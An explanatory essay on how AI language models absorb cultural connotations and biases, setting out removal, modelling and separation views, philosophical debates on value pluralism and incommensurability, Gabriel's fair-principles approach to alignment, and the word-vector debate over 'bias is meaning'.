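# Cultural connotation as bias or as meaning: how AI systems represent varied values

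## The question and the words it is asked in

Cultural connotation is what a word, gesture or image suggests to a community beyond what it refers to. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up connotations from the human writing they are trained on, and developers then adjust the models towards answers that human or AI judges prefer. The same words have different connotations in different communities, so a model that interprets one group well can misinterpret another. Some connotations are contemptuous, and a model that reproduces them faithfully can do harm. Researchers disagree about whether to remove such associations from models, represent them more carefully, or keep them as knowledge and limit their effect on decisions.

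An everyday remark about weight illustrates most of the difficulty. For *Perceptions of overweight and obesity among Chinese immigrants in Melbourne, Australia*, Wang-Chen, Kellow and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people. One reported hearing "you need to lose weight, your belly is so big" and added that people say it for your own good. Most of the 25 did not find such comments hurtful, and some valued them as a sign of care. Wang-Chen and colleagues warn that Westerners could find the same words rude or intrusive. They interviewed no Westerners, but their participants had noticed that Australians seldom mention anyone's weight, and some took the silence for indifference.

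Suppose someone in Melbourne gets this remark from an aunt and asks a chatbot how to reply. A system that has learned only the Western reading will probably treat the remark as body-shaming and draft a cool reply about boundaries, and the user will answer a kindness with a rebuke. Copying the practice would also cause problems, because a chatbot that told users they were too fat would lack the closeness that makes the words acceptable. A system that learned the whole pattern would learn contempt as well as care. In the interviews, one man said that very obese people waste public resources, and another participant said that being fat means admitting you are not as good as others.

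### Denotation, connotation, convention

The denotation of a word is what it refers to. "Fat", said of a person, denotes a certain amount of body weight. Its connotation is what it also suggests, such as approval, status or membership of a group, and this varies widely. In Iganga, Uganda, according to *‘Change means sacrificing a good life’*, the local word for an obese person also means "a very important person", so the connotation has become a second dictionary meaning. Yet the people with suspected diabetes in the same study saw weight as sickness. In the focus groups of *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand Physical Activity and Weight Management Among Bangladeshis*, Bangladeshi New Yorkers quoted "you ate and got fat, and you look very good" as praise, but one woman said that nobody likes fatness any more. Because connotations differ even within this group, "the Bangladeshi connotation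 of fat" is too coarse a description.

A social convention is a shared practice that determines what an act or phrase counts as in a community. Most of the Melbourne interviewees take a relative's comment on your belly as a reminder or an expression of concern. Cross-cultural pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that compares such practices across cultures. Its starting point, according to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), is that people in different cultures express the same intention in different words and grammar.

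It can be hard to tell a difference of convention from a difference in literal meaning. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 49 British and American participants to rate sentences containing words like "quite" and "very". The British participants read "quite" as weaker. This could be because the word means less in Britain, or because British listeners expect polite hedging and discount it. To test this, the researchers moved the words from a speaker to a narrator, who has nobody to be polite to. The gap for "very" closed but the gap for "quite" stayed, which suggests that "quite" differs in literal meaning. The researchers then fitted a mathematical model of the listener to the ratings. The best fit needed both different literal meanings and different habits of reasoning about why a speaker adds a word. Politeness contributed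 almost nothing to the fit, though the ratings they used may have measured it badly.

Personal association is the overtone that a word or act has for one individual. One woman in Melbourne said that comments on her weight made her uncomfortable, although she knew the convention and knew that people meant well. People also differ over plainer words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used similarity ratings and feature judgements to estimate that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. They also found that people wrongly assume others share their own meanings. An AI system therefore cannot infer a person's reaction from their nationality.

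### Three things that people call bias

Machine-learning researchers sometimes use "bias" with no reproach at all, for the expectations that a learner brings to new evidence. The usual name for such an expectation, when it takes the form of a probability, is a prior. Machino and colleagues' model listener needs one. It hears words $w$ and works out the state of the world $s$, for instance how helpful some baking tips really were:

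$$P(s \mid w) \propto P(w \mid s)\, P(s)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that a speaker would choose those words if $s$ were true. The second is the prior, which is how likely $s$ was before anyone spoke. Machino and colleagues used a bell curve centred on the average because their participants' ratings roughly followed one. Treating every state as equally likely is also a prior, so deleting the bell curve would not make the listener more neutral.

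A cultural association is a link between concepts that a system has learned, whether or not the link does harm. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, trained a simple model on *New York Times* articles and found that it linked obesity to women, immorality, poor health and low social class. The link to poor health carries some medical information (the correlations exist, though researchers dispute the causes), while the link to immorality reflects the newspaper and its readers. Nothing in the model marks this difference, because it learned both links from how often words appear together.

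From here on, "association" means a learned regularity, and "prejudice" means a person or system acting on one in a way that wrongs people. In a crude example from *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), an early image-reading model produced "lazy" and "unprofessional" for pictures of obese people. A photograph of a body is no evidence of laziness, so the description would wrong the person in the picture if it reached a hiring file. The same association would wrong nobody in an answer to a sociologist's question about stereotypes of fat people.

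Calling a use wrong appeals to some standard, and AI research is often vague about which one. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making language systems behave in socially desirable ways. The label their annotators gave most often to a paper's target was "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska borrow from social science a distinction between values, norms and moral judgements. Values are abstract goals, such as equality, that apply across situations. Norms are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, which other people enforce. Moral judgements sort conduct into right and wrong, and so justify praise and blame. In the example of the aunt, the value might be care for your family, and the norm might be that relatives may comment on your body. "Fat people waste public resources" is a moral judgement. A listener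 can share the value, dislike the norm and reject the judgement. Dönmez and Falenska add that cultures generally differ less in which values they hold than in how much weight they give each one.

### How a model acquires associations

Arseniev-Koehler and Foster's model stores each word as a list of numbers, random at first. Given a scrap of text with a gap, such as "obesity is ? for health", it uses the numbers for the surrounding words to estimate which word is missing. The training procedure compares this estimate with the word the journalist wrote and adjusts the numbers to make that word more probable next time. After many passes over 103,581 articles, words that appear in similar surroundings have similar numbers. In learning to predict missing words, the model picked up the association between fatness and shame from articles that use shared vocabulary for both, without anyone specifying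 it.

Chatbots use far larger networks of a different design, but their first stage of training, pretraining, works on the same principle. The network predicts the next piece of text, is corrected, and repeats this over an enormous collection of documents, so it matters a good deal whose documents they are. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted matched American and British forms in six pretraining collections. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. Spelling is a trivial part of culture, but it is easy to count, and other American conventions may well arrive in the same documents. Models still learn the minority form. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), an early ChatGPT shifted its interpretation of "bonnet" between a car part and a hat depending on whether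 the user claimed to be British or American. The imbalance in the data skews the default interpretation, which users get when they don't say who they are.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model to imitate example conversations, a step they call supervised fine-tuning. They then use preference training to adjust the model towards the replies that judges prefer. The judges, who may be human or AI, compare alternative replies to the same request. Often a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score replies, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring ones. Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. During preference training, the model can learn the judges' own sense of what sounds polite, caring or offensive. It can also learn to use more American English. Nayeem and Rafiei examined public datasets for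 preference, reward and safety training and found that 81% of the matched forms were American.

*Value Drifts* (2025) traced how this later training changed small models' stances on contested topics such as abortion. Fine-tuning on example conversations largely set the stances, and preference training on two popular public datasets then barely changed them. Datasets with sharper disagreements might change them more.

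Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared a large Llama 3 model before and after all of its post-training. They asked the model whether it agreed with statements tying "black" to negative traits, guilt and weapons. Its agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. They also asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with items such as a wallet and a revolver. The share of answers that paired "black" with the bad item rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%. Post-training changed what this model would endorse, but the association still shaped its answers when the question did not appear to be about race.

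### Three positions

On the removal view, developers should remove cultural associations from a system's representations or its outputs. The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral and stigmatising versions of patient notes, kept the vital signs and laboratory results identical, and asked nine leading models to choose a treatment. In the obesity case, the patient had knee pain, and the options ranged from continuing the current plan to both ordering a scan and referring the patient to a surgeon. A single stigmatising sentence pushed decisions towards less care, and more sentences pushed them further. The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's race, gender or age did.

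Some of the pairs differ in more than tone. "Frequently overuses oxycodone" implies a higher frequency than "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", so a careful reader might fairly treat them differently. But writing that a patient "is insisting" on his pain score, instead of just giving the score as the neutral note does, adds no clinical fact. Doubting language like this shifted treatment most.

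The weakness of milder remedies strengthens the argument for removal. For each condition, Huang and colleagues told the worst-affected model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding. This helped less than giving the model more room to reason, which itself only reduced the effect. The models could not reliably identify the language that was influencing them. If an association can affect a decision without the model or its user noticing, a promise to keep the association but never misuse it is worth little. Huang and colleagues want developers to neutralise the stigma inside the model itself. A system built this way would translate the aunt's remark plainly, without attaching approval or disapproval to the size of anyone's belly. It would never volunteer such a comment, and if the remark appeared in a medical record, it would not influence treatment. But the system could explain little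 about why the aunt thought she was being kind.

Holders of the modelling view see that silence as the failure. They take cultural associations to be part of what people mean (hence the slogan "bias is meaning"), so they think a system should represent both the associations and who holds them. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a camera records the same contraction of the eyelid whether someone twitches, winks or parodies a wink. A "thin" description covers only the contraction, while a "thick" one includes the intention and the social code that make it a wink. Schmer-Galunder regards the standard technical fixes, better data and debiasing algorithms, as thin because they impose categories without accounting for what those categories mean to the people involved. If the aunt's convention is removed, another will replace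 it, most likely the one that dominates the training data.

A system on the modelling view would take into account who said the words and to whom. It would offer the reading that most of the Melbourne interviewees gave, mention that some women there wanted the comments to stop, and attribute the "rude" reading to the people who hold it. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, similarly calls for evaluations that report distributions of answers and show whose values a system enacts, instead of giving a single verdict. The thick description such a system needs is hard to obtain. Anthropologists spend one to three years in the field for it, which Schmer-Galunder concedes is impractical here, and a shortcut such as "Chinese people take this as care" would be a stereotype, even if well meant.

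The separation view starts from the difference between knowing an association and acting on it. On this view, a system should know that fat people are stereotyped as lazy, partly because it cannot recognise a slur otherwise, and something should govern how it uses that knowledge. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. For example, a shop may ban baseball caps at work, but American law requires it to accommodate a hijab. Instructing models to be unbiased generally made them worse at the questions that call for different treatment. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that they were not. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that such failures need not mean models lack the capacity, because they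 may be replacing the hard question of whether a difference matters with the easy rule of treating everyone alike.

Sun and colleagues offer the most direct support for keeping knowledge about race in a model. In a smaller Llama 3 model, they replaced the internal activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a sentence that was plainly about race. Prejudiced pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Their explanation is that a model has to detect that race is at issue before its safety training takes effect. The lower rate is still well above chance, so the change reduced the bias but did not remove it.

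In the aunt's case, a system that followed the separation view would explain that she may well mean the comment kindly, but it would not comment on the user's weight. If the same user later asked for help with a job application, it would not treat "fat" as implying "undisciplined". This works only if the system can tell these occasions apart. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to pay more attention to group differences, the models recognized more of the real ones but also drew more distinctions where none belonged. Even the explanation can have consequences, because "she means it kindly" gives the user information but can also sound like advice to put up with the comments when she wants them to stop.

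## What value pluralism claims

The user with the outspoken aunt wants to stay close to her family and wants people to stop judging her body. A sharp reply might serve one wish at the expense of the other. Philosophers disagree about whether she faces two values or only one, such as happiness, which the possible replies serve to different degrees. If happiness were the only basic value, a system could in principle compare one family's habits with the neighbours' on a single scale, and only facts about happiness would remain in dispute. If there are several basic values, two communities could agree on all the facts, reason well and still live differently.

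### One value or several

Value monists hold that there is one ultimate value. For a hedonistic utilitarian, that value is pleasure, and friendship and honesty matter only so far as they produce it. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one and can conflict. W. D. Ross, for example, thought that we have several basic duties with nothing in common. Monists and pluralists disagree only about what is valuable at the most basic level. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out, almost everyone accepts that many different things are valuable, and a monist can treat them all as sources of the one ultimate good. So a company can train its chatbot to be helpful, honest and harmless without taking a side.

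Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued for pluralism from regret. Someone can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what she gave up, which is odd if the better option contained more of the only thing that matters. Thomas Hurka replied on behalf of monists that if you can give five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Ben, you should choose Ben, but you may still be sorry that Ann gets nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that this is not moral regret, because on the monist's own theory only the total matters morally. Monists also appeal to simplicity, since a bare list of values doesn't explain why those values are on it. Patricia Marino responds that an explanation with fewer principles is no better if there really are several values. It is hard to say which side is right, though ordinary experience supports the pluralists.

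The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who influenced many later pluralists, held that liberty and equality fundamentally conflict, and that people sometimes cannot make a reasoned choice between such goods. Williams agreed that some conflicts have no rational resolution, but denied that this is true of every choice between different values. He called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people need a common measure to weigh two considerations. For example, a council that pays extra for a handsome bridge weighs beauty against money without treating beauty as a kind of money.

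Pluralists often explain how people manage this by appealing to practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the good judgement of an experienced person. Thomas Nagel thought this faculty appears in individual decisions rather than in general principles, but critics find it mysterious. If Nagel is right, a written list of values will leave out much of what people know about applying them.

### The small-improvement argument

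Philosophers use "incommensurable" in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that such options exist.

Joseph Raz's example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Call the legal career $L$ and the musical one $C$, and suppose that neither seems better than the other. Now improve the legal career slightly, say with a small pay rise, and call the result $L^+$. Clearly $L^+$ is better than $L$. But the pay rise does not seem to make law better than music. If the two original careers had been exactly equal, it would have done so:

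$$L^+ \succ L \ \text{ and } \ L \sim C \ \Rightarrow \ L^+ \succ C$$

Here $\succ$ means "is better than" and $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". Since $L^+$ is not better than $C$, the original careers are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, so none of the three familiar relations holds between them.

This matters for preference training because a reward model gives each reply a single score. Two scores are either equal or one is higher, so they cannot represent Raz's pattern. If two very different replies had equal scores, any tiny improvement to one would rank it above the other.

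Some philosophers reply that one career is better but we can't tell which. That would explain why a small pay rise doesn't settle the question, since it is small compared with our uncertainty. The reply is hard to refute, but it is less convincing when the chooser knows both lives well and still cannot rank them.

Others, including John Broome, attribute these cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. On this view, it is indeterminate which of the familiar relations holds between the careers, whereas Raz thinks none of them does. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out genuine incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle about comparative words that has attracted many counterexamples. The modest version seems stronger. Everyone already accepts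 that language is vague, so if vagueness explains the cases, nobody needs a more mysterious notion.

Ruth Chang accepts that none of the three relations holds but denies that the options are incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". In one of her examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang's premise is that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable items incomparable. So the next sculptor up is also comparable with Mozart, and so on back to Michelangelo.

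Several philosophers have objected to this argument. It looks like the old paradox in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, so nobody is ever bald. Chang needs a reason to trust small steps in this argument when they lead to a false conclusion in the paradox.

Which of these replies is right affects what a person should do. Suppose the musician may choose either career whenever neither is better. She chooses music, later swaps it for a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, then swaps that for a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each swap looks permissible, but together they leave her with a worse career than she started with. Chang answers that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and so create a reason to stick with it. If two replies to the aunt are on a par, a developer who trains a chatbot always to favour one makes that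 commitment for the user.

Raz also thought that some incommensurability comes from social convention. If a stranger offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you will probably be indignant. Raz's explanation was that refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of what it takes to have such a relationship, not that companionship is worth more. He thought the convention of marriage makes this so. Chang objected that incommensurability then depends on which conventions you take part in. That dependence matters for a system that has to interpret people, since a chatbot that estimated a fair price for the month would misunderstand the marriage.

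### When description and evaluation share a word

Thick concepts describe and evaluate at once, while thin ones, such as "good" and "wrong", mostly evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) gives "kind", "tactful", "boorish" and "cruel" as examples of thick concepts. (Ryle's "thick description" is a different idea.) "Rude", which an outsider might call the aunt's remark, is also thick, because it both criticises her and describes how she behaved.

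Separabilists such as R. M. Hare think we can split such a concept into a neutral description and an attitude. On a simple version of this view, "rude" means "breaks the local conventions of respect", with disapproval added, and anyone can drop the disapproval and keep the description.

John McDowell's objection is known as the disentangling argument. People call many different acts cruel, such as pulling the wings off a fly, mocking a stammer, or refusing to speak to a child for a week. Described neutrally, these acts have little in common. Someone who did not see what people objected to in them could memorise a full list of such acts and still not know whether a new act belonged on it. McDowell concluded that we have no reason to expect a purely neutral description to pick out the same acts. Separabilists can answer that the description exists but is too complicated to put into other words,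 or that an outsider can learn what people object to without sharing the objection.

If a language model can label new acts as cruel, that would not show that a neutral description is enough to apply the word. The model does not obviously disapprove of anything, but it learned the word from people who did. Williams took a position in between, holding that a perceptive observer can follow a community's use of a thick concept by imagining its evaluative point, without sharing the value. This is close to what the separation view requires of a machine.

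Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to attack the supposed gap between facts and values. Roughly, she argued that conduct is rude when it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and that anyone who accepts those facts about an act must accept that it was rude. A defender of the gap can reply that someone who despises etiquette may accept the facts and still refuse to use the word. Foot's condition still helps with the aunt, because whether her remark shows a lack of respect depends partly on the convention she is following. An outsider who calls it rude may therefore have the facts wrong as well as a different attitude.

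Philosophers also disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only comes from how people use it. If it comes from use, a speaker can use the word and make clear that no criticism is intended. If it is part of the meaning, a neutral writer has to find another word, and on McDowell's view there may not be one that covers the same cases.

Anyone who wants to remove evaluation from language has to assume that it can be separated from description, which is easier in some cases than others. The doubt in "is insisting", from Huang and colleagues' medical notes, is easy to remove. If a social worker writes that a father was cruel to his son, and a system changes this to "shouted at the boy and withheld his dinner", the new sentence could equally describe a tired parent on a bad evening. More detail would help, but if McDowell is right, the system could not choose the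 relevant details for a neutral version without already understanding what makes conduct cruel.

"Bias" can work like a thick concept. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that people who call an algorithm biased are often both describing it and demanding that someone fix it, compensate its victims or restrict its use, and that they owe a justification to whoever they demand this of. An engineer who promises only to "remove the bias" has therefore made a moral judgement about which associations are objectionable.

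### Relativism and reasonable disagreement

Pluralism is a claim about how many basic values there are. It does not imply moral relativism, the view that whether a moral judgement is true depends on the standards of some culture or person. Ross thought there were several basic duties and that they bound everyone. Weinstock (1998) adds in *Moral pluralism* that pluralists, unlike relativists, recognise rational limits on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can say that family candour and bodily privacy are both real values, that the Melbourne families and their neighbours weigh them differently, and that contempt for fat people is not a value anywhere. She can also say that the interviewee who thought very obese people waste public resources was wrong.

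The same words can be caring in one family and insulting in another. This is a fact about convention that even the strictest monist can accept, so it does not imply relativism either. A system that follows the modelling view and reports whose convention it is does not endorse anything by doing so. It would be relativist only if it also inferred that a practice is right because a community approves of it.

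Political pluralism is a claim about institutions. John Rawls argued that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, so the state needs terms that people with different outlooks can all accept, even if for different reasons. One person may support freedom of conscience because God wants sincere belief, another because governments are poor judges of religious questions. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. Some liberals, following Berlin, base their politics on value pluralism, but a monist can support toleration too.

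The word "reasonable" matters here because people also disagree out of ignorance, self-interest or spite. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, count a moral disagreement as reasonable when the opposing worldviews are each coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as freedom of thought, individual rights and tolerance. For example, they think people can reasonably disagree about whether a self-driving car should protect younger people at the expense of older ones. The view that the car should swerve towards a despised minority would not meet this standard, even if someone held it just as sincerely.

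This test excludes many views. A tradition that puts parents' authority above individual rights may count as unreasonable by definition, whatever its reasons. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which derives guidelines for AI from Rawls, concedes that the guidelines were written for liberal democracies and may not apply universally. Another objection is that Rawls expected too much agreement even among liberals. According to *reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political*, reasonable people also disagree about most political questions, with only a few, highly abstract exceptions.

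### Gabriel's case for fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate goals and values. Gabriel first asks what a system should be aligned with. Following instructions literally can produce results the user didn't want, as King Midas's wish did. Preferences revealed by behaviour are also inadequate, because people want things that harm them and sometimes want to harm others. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. A system that learned only from their choices would treat their resignation as contentment. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles, which can combine a user's wishes with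 limits that protect other people.

Gabriel then asks whose principles these should be. No existing moral theory seems to capture the whole truth about morality. Even if someone discovered the true one, reasonable people would still reject it, and evidence and argument would probably not persuade them. Building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on everyone else, which Gabriel thinks could become a form of domination. So the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements.

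Gabriel considers three ways of finding principles that people with different values could accept, and has doubts about each. One is to look for an existing overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, which people defend by drawing on African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most decisions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance and have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness. The review also found that interpretations of these principles varied widely and that regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

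Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or social position. Gabriel expects them to choose safety, probably some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off most. The last way is to combine people's actual views, either by aggregating them or through discussion and voting. Aggregation is limited by the impossibility theorems of Kenneth Arrow and his successors, which show that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates some mild-looking condition.

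Gabriel allows that societies might align AI with their own principles of justice up to a point. But he is not a relativist, because he thinks developers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices even where most people support those practices.

Gabriel's later restatement with Geoff Keeling, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), criticises two popular targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". It argues that both leave too much open when systems work in many settings for many parties, and that both lack the right kind of justification because they overlook what we owe to the people the system affects. The proper target, it argues, is whatever principles fair processes produce. These can differ between contexts, which could suit the separation view.

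One objection is that fairness is itself a moral commitment. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson distinguishes three ways of handling disagreement: apply a moral theory, find a compromise, or treat people's opinions as evidence of the moral truth. Choosing compromise over the other two is a contestable moral choice. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that combining people's views only moves the deep moral commitments elsewhere, often out of sight. Gabriel can accept much of this, since he openly starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. But he then has little to offer people who reject that conviction, though his approach was meant to include them.

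Condorcet's jury theorem gives some grounds for hope that a large enough crowd could find the moral truth and make compromise unnecessary, but only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Schuster and Kilov point out that when dermatologists disagree about a mole, they can order a biopsy. There is no such test for a contested moral question, so we cannot check whether the voters' chance of being right is above or below 50%.

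Schuster and Kilov also doubt that current training methods could make a system's decisions legitimate. They imagine that citizens vote on a set of principles, one of which favours the common good, and that developers use these to train a system that advises judges on sentencing. The system then recommends long sentences for minor drug offences. The citizens chose the principle, but they could not have foreseen what the system would learn from it and cannot fully inspect the result. This seems right, but voters cannot foresee how judges will apply a statute either. Schuster and Kilov base their proposal on how people accept decisions by unelected officials. They want indirect democratic oversight of AI systems, and systems that can give reasons people can contest.

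Even if people agreed on principles, they would still have to decide how to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of preference-labelling cases the stated principles conflict or favour neither reply, so the choice has to rest on something else. He adds that these judgements often appear only in a model's answers once people are using it, so an audit based on other text can miss them. For example, people who agree that a chatbot should respect both a user's dignity and her family ties could still disagree about whether it should tell her that her aunt meant well.

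## Word associations: removing gender from word vectors

In the summer of 2016, two groups of researchers reported that software trained on ordinary text linked men with careers and women with the home. One group published a method for deleting the link. The other argued that the link was part of what the words meant, and that developers should leave it in place and control what machines did with it. Both groups worked with word vectors, which are much simpler than today's chatbots. This makes their dispute easier to judge, because anyone can find an association in the vectors, delete it and measure what remains.

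### Measuring associations

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word by the words around it, as in Arseniev-Koehler and Foster's model of newspaper articles. In *FAQ for our semantics paper*, Bryson (2017) notes that "cat" and "dog" can both follow "I need to go home and feed my", but "justice" cannot. "Cat" and "dog" therefore get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

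Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used this measure to imitate a psychological test. In the Implicit Association Test, people pair concepts as fast as they can. They are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces speed with the cosine ("embedding" is another name for a set of word vectors). Given a list $A$ of pleasant words and a list $B$ of unpleasant ones, each word $w$ gets a score:

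$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

"Rose" scores above zero if it is closer on average to words like "caress" and "rainbow" than to words like "vomit" and "poison". The test then compares a list $X$ of flowers with a list $Y$ of insects:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

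The denominator is the standard deviation of the scores across all the words, so the effect size $d$ measures the gap between flowers and insects in standard deviations. It is 0 if the two lists have the same average score and cannot go above 2. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers calculate how often a random split of the same words into two lists would produce one at least as large.

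Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on ready-made vectors built from 840 billion words of web text. The effect size was 1.50 for flowers and insects paired with pleasant and unpleasant words, 1.41 for European American and African American first names paired with the same kind of words, and 1.81 for male and female names paired with career and family words. The human test had given 0.72 for the last pairing, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, because the human figure depends on how much people's reactions vary and the vector figure depends on how much words vary.

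They also found that the vectors reflected facts about employment. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of that job in the United States in 2015. Machine translation can turn such a regularity into a claim about a particular person. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time turned two sentences with that pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". The Turkish sentence did not specify the nurse's sex, even if labour statistics might justify a guess.

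### "Bias is meaning"

Caliskan and colleagues concluded from these results that if a word's meaning is the way people use it, and vectors summarise that use, then the stereotypes in the vectors are part of its meaning. Their slogan was "bias is meaning". They used "bias" neutrally and reserved "prejudice" for the unacceptable kind.

They expected that removing only the prejudice would be difficult. The vectors seemed to contain every association that psychologists had documented, too many to list. People also disagree about which associations are prejudiced. Both human subjects and word vectors show more stigma towards mental illness than physical illness, and it is unclear who should decide whether that needs correcting. An association that does harm in one task can also be useful in another. A link between men and engineering should not influence software that screens job applicants, but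 it would help a historian infer from old advertisements who did which work. Corrections that ignore the task can also go wrong, as they did in Google's image generator in 2024.

Under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness", Caliskan and colleagues proposed an alternative to debiasing that was an early statement of the separation view. They divided an AI system into perception and action, and argued that debiasing distorts the system's perception of the world without regulating how it acts. Prejudice could also return through proxies, which are other features that correlate with the deleted one. People absorb stereotypes too, but parents and teachers can tell them that prejudice is wrong, and Caliskan and colleagues thought machines might need similar explicit instruction. Narayanan, in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, proposed making this a separate component of the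 system. Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, gave the example of a phone keyboard, which predicts the next word from how people write but never helps complete certain words because a programmer has ruled them out.

Caliskan and colleagues (2017) were more cautious in the version they published in *Science*. Its title dropped "necessarily" and changed "human biases" to "human-like biases". The article kept the effect sizes and the correlation but left out the slogan and the section on awareness. In the draft they had viewed debiasing "with skepticism", but now they called their own work "complementary" to it. They said only that the contexts of words capture much of what we mean by meaning. They still recommended explicit rules of conduct alongside what a system learns from statistics. Bryson later wrote that the three of them were "slightly mortified"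 by parts of the draft, but she didn't say which.

The supplement to the *Science* article also showed that some results depended on the text used to train the vectors. With vectors trained on Google News, the effect size for gender and careers was 1.89, slightly higher than before. The effect size for racially associated names fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and an association between old people's names and unpleasantness disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues attributed the weaker results to names that were too rare in the smaller collection. The gender result is therefore the safest basis for further work.

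### From use to meaning

Hal Daumé, a computer scientist, questioned the slogan in a comment under Narayanan's post. He did not see how "male" could be part of the meaning of "doctor". He added that if the researchers defined meaning as use, it would follow from the definition that bias is meaning, so their experiments could not have shown it. Bryson conceded that it might be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning", but maintained that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use.

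"She is a doctor" is not a contradiction, so being male is not part of what "doctor" denotes, though it may be part of the word's connotation. A learner of English who can't see why people say "male nurse" but rarely "female nurse" has missed something that native speakers know. Some of what the vectors contain is neither denotation nor connotation. If half of all engineers were women in twenty years, the vector for "engineer" would probably shift, but the word would still denote the same job.

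Word vectors store all of this in the same numbers, along with associations that few people believe. Bryson's own example is the link between "right hand" and "good", which psychologists still find, although for centuries almost nobody in Europe has thought that the left side of the body is bad. Another commenter, Harald Korneliussen, pointed out that an article attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it by repeatedly mentioning the two together. So we can't infer meaning directly from use if "use" means which words occur near which. The experiments do support the weaker claim that some associations are connotations speakers rely on, and that a method that deletes associations wholesale may delete those too.

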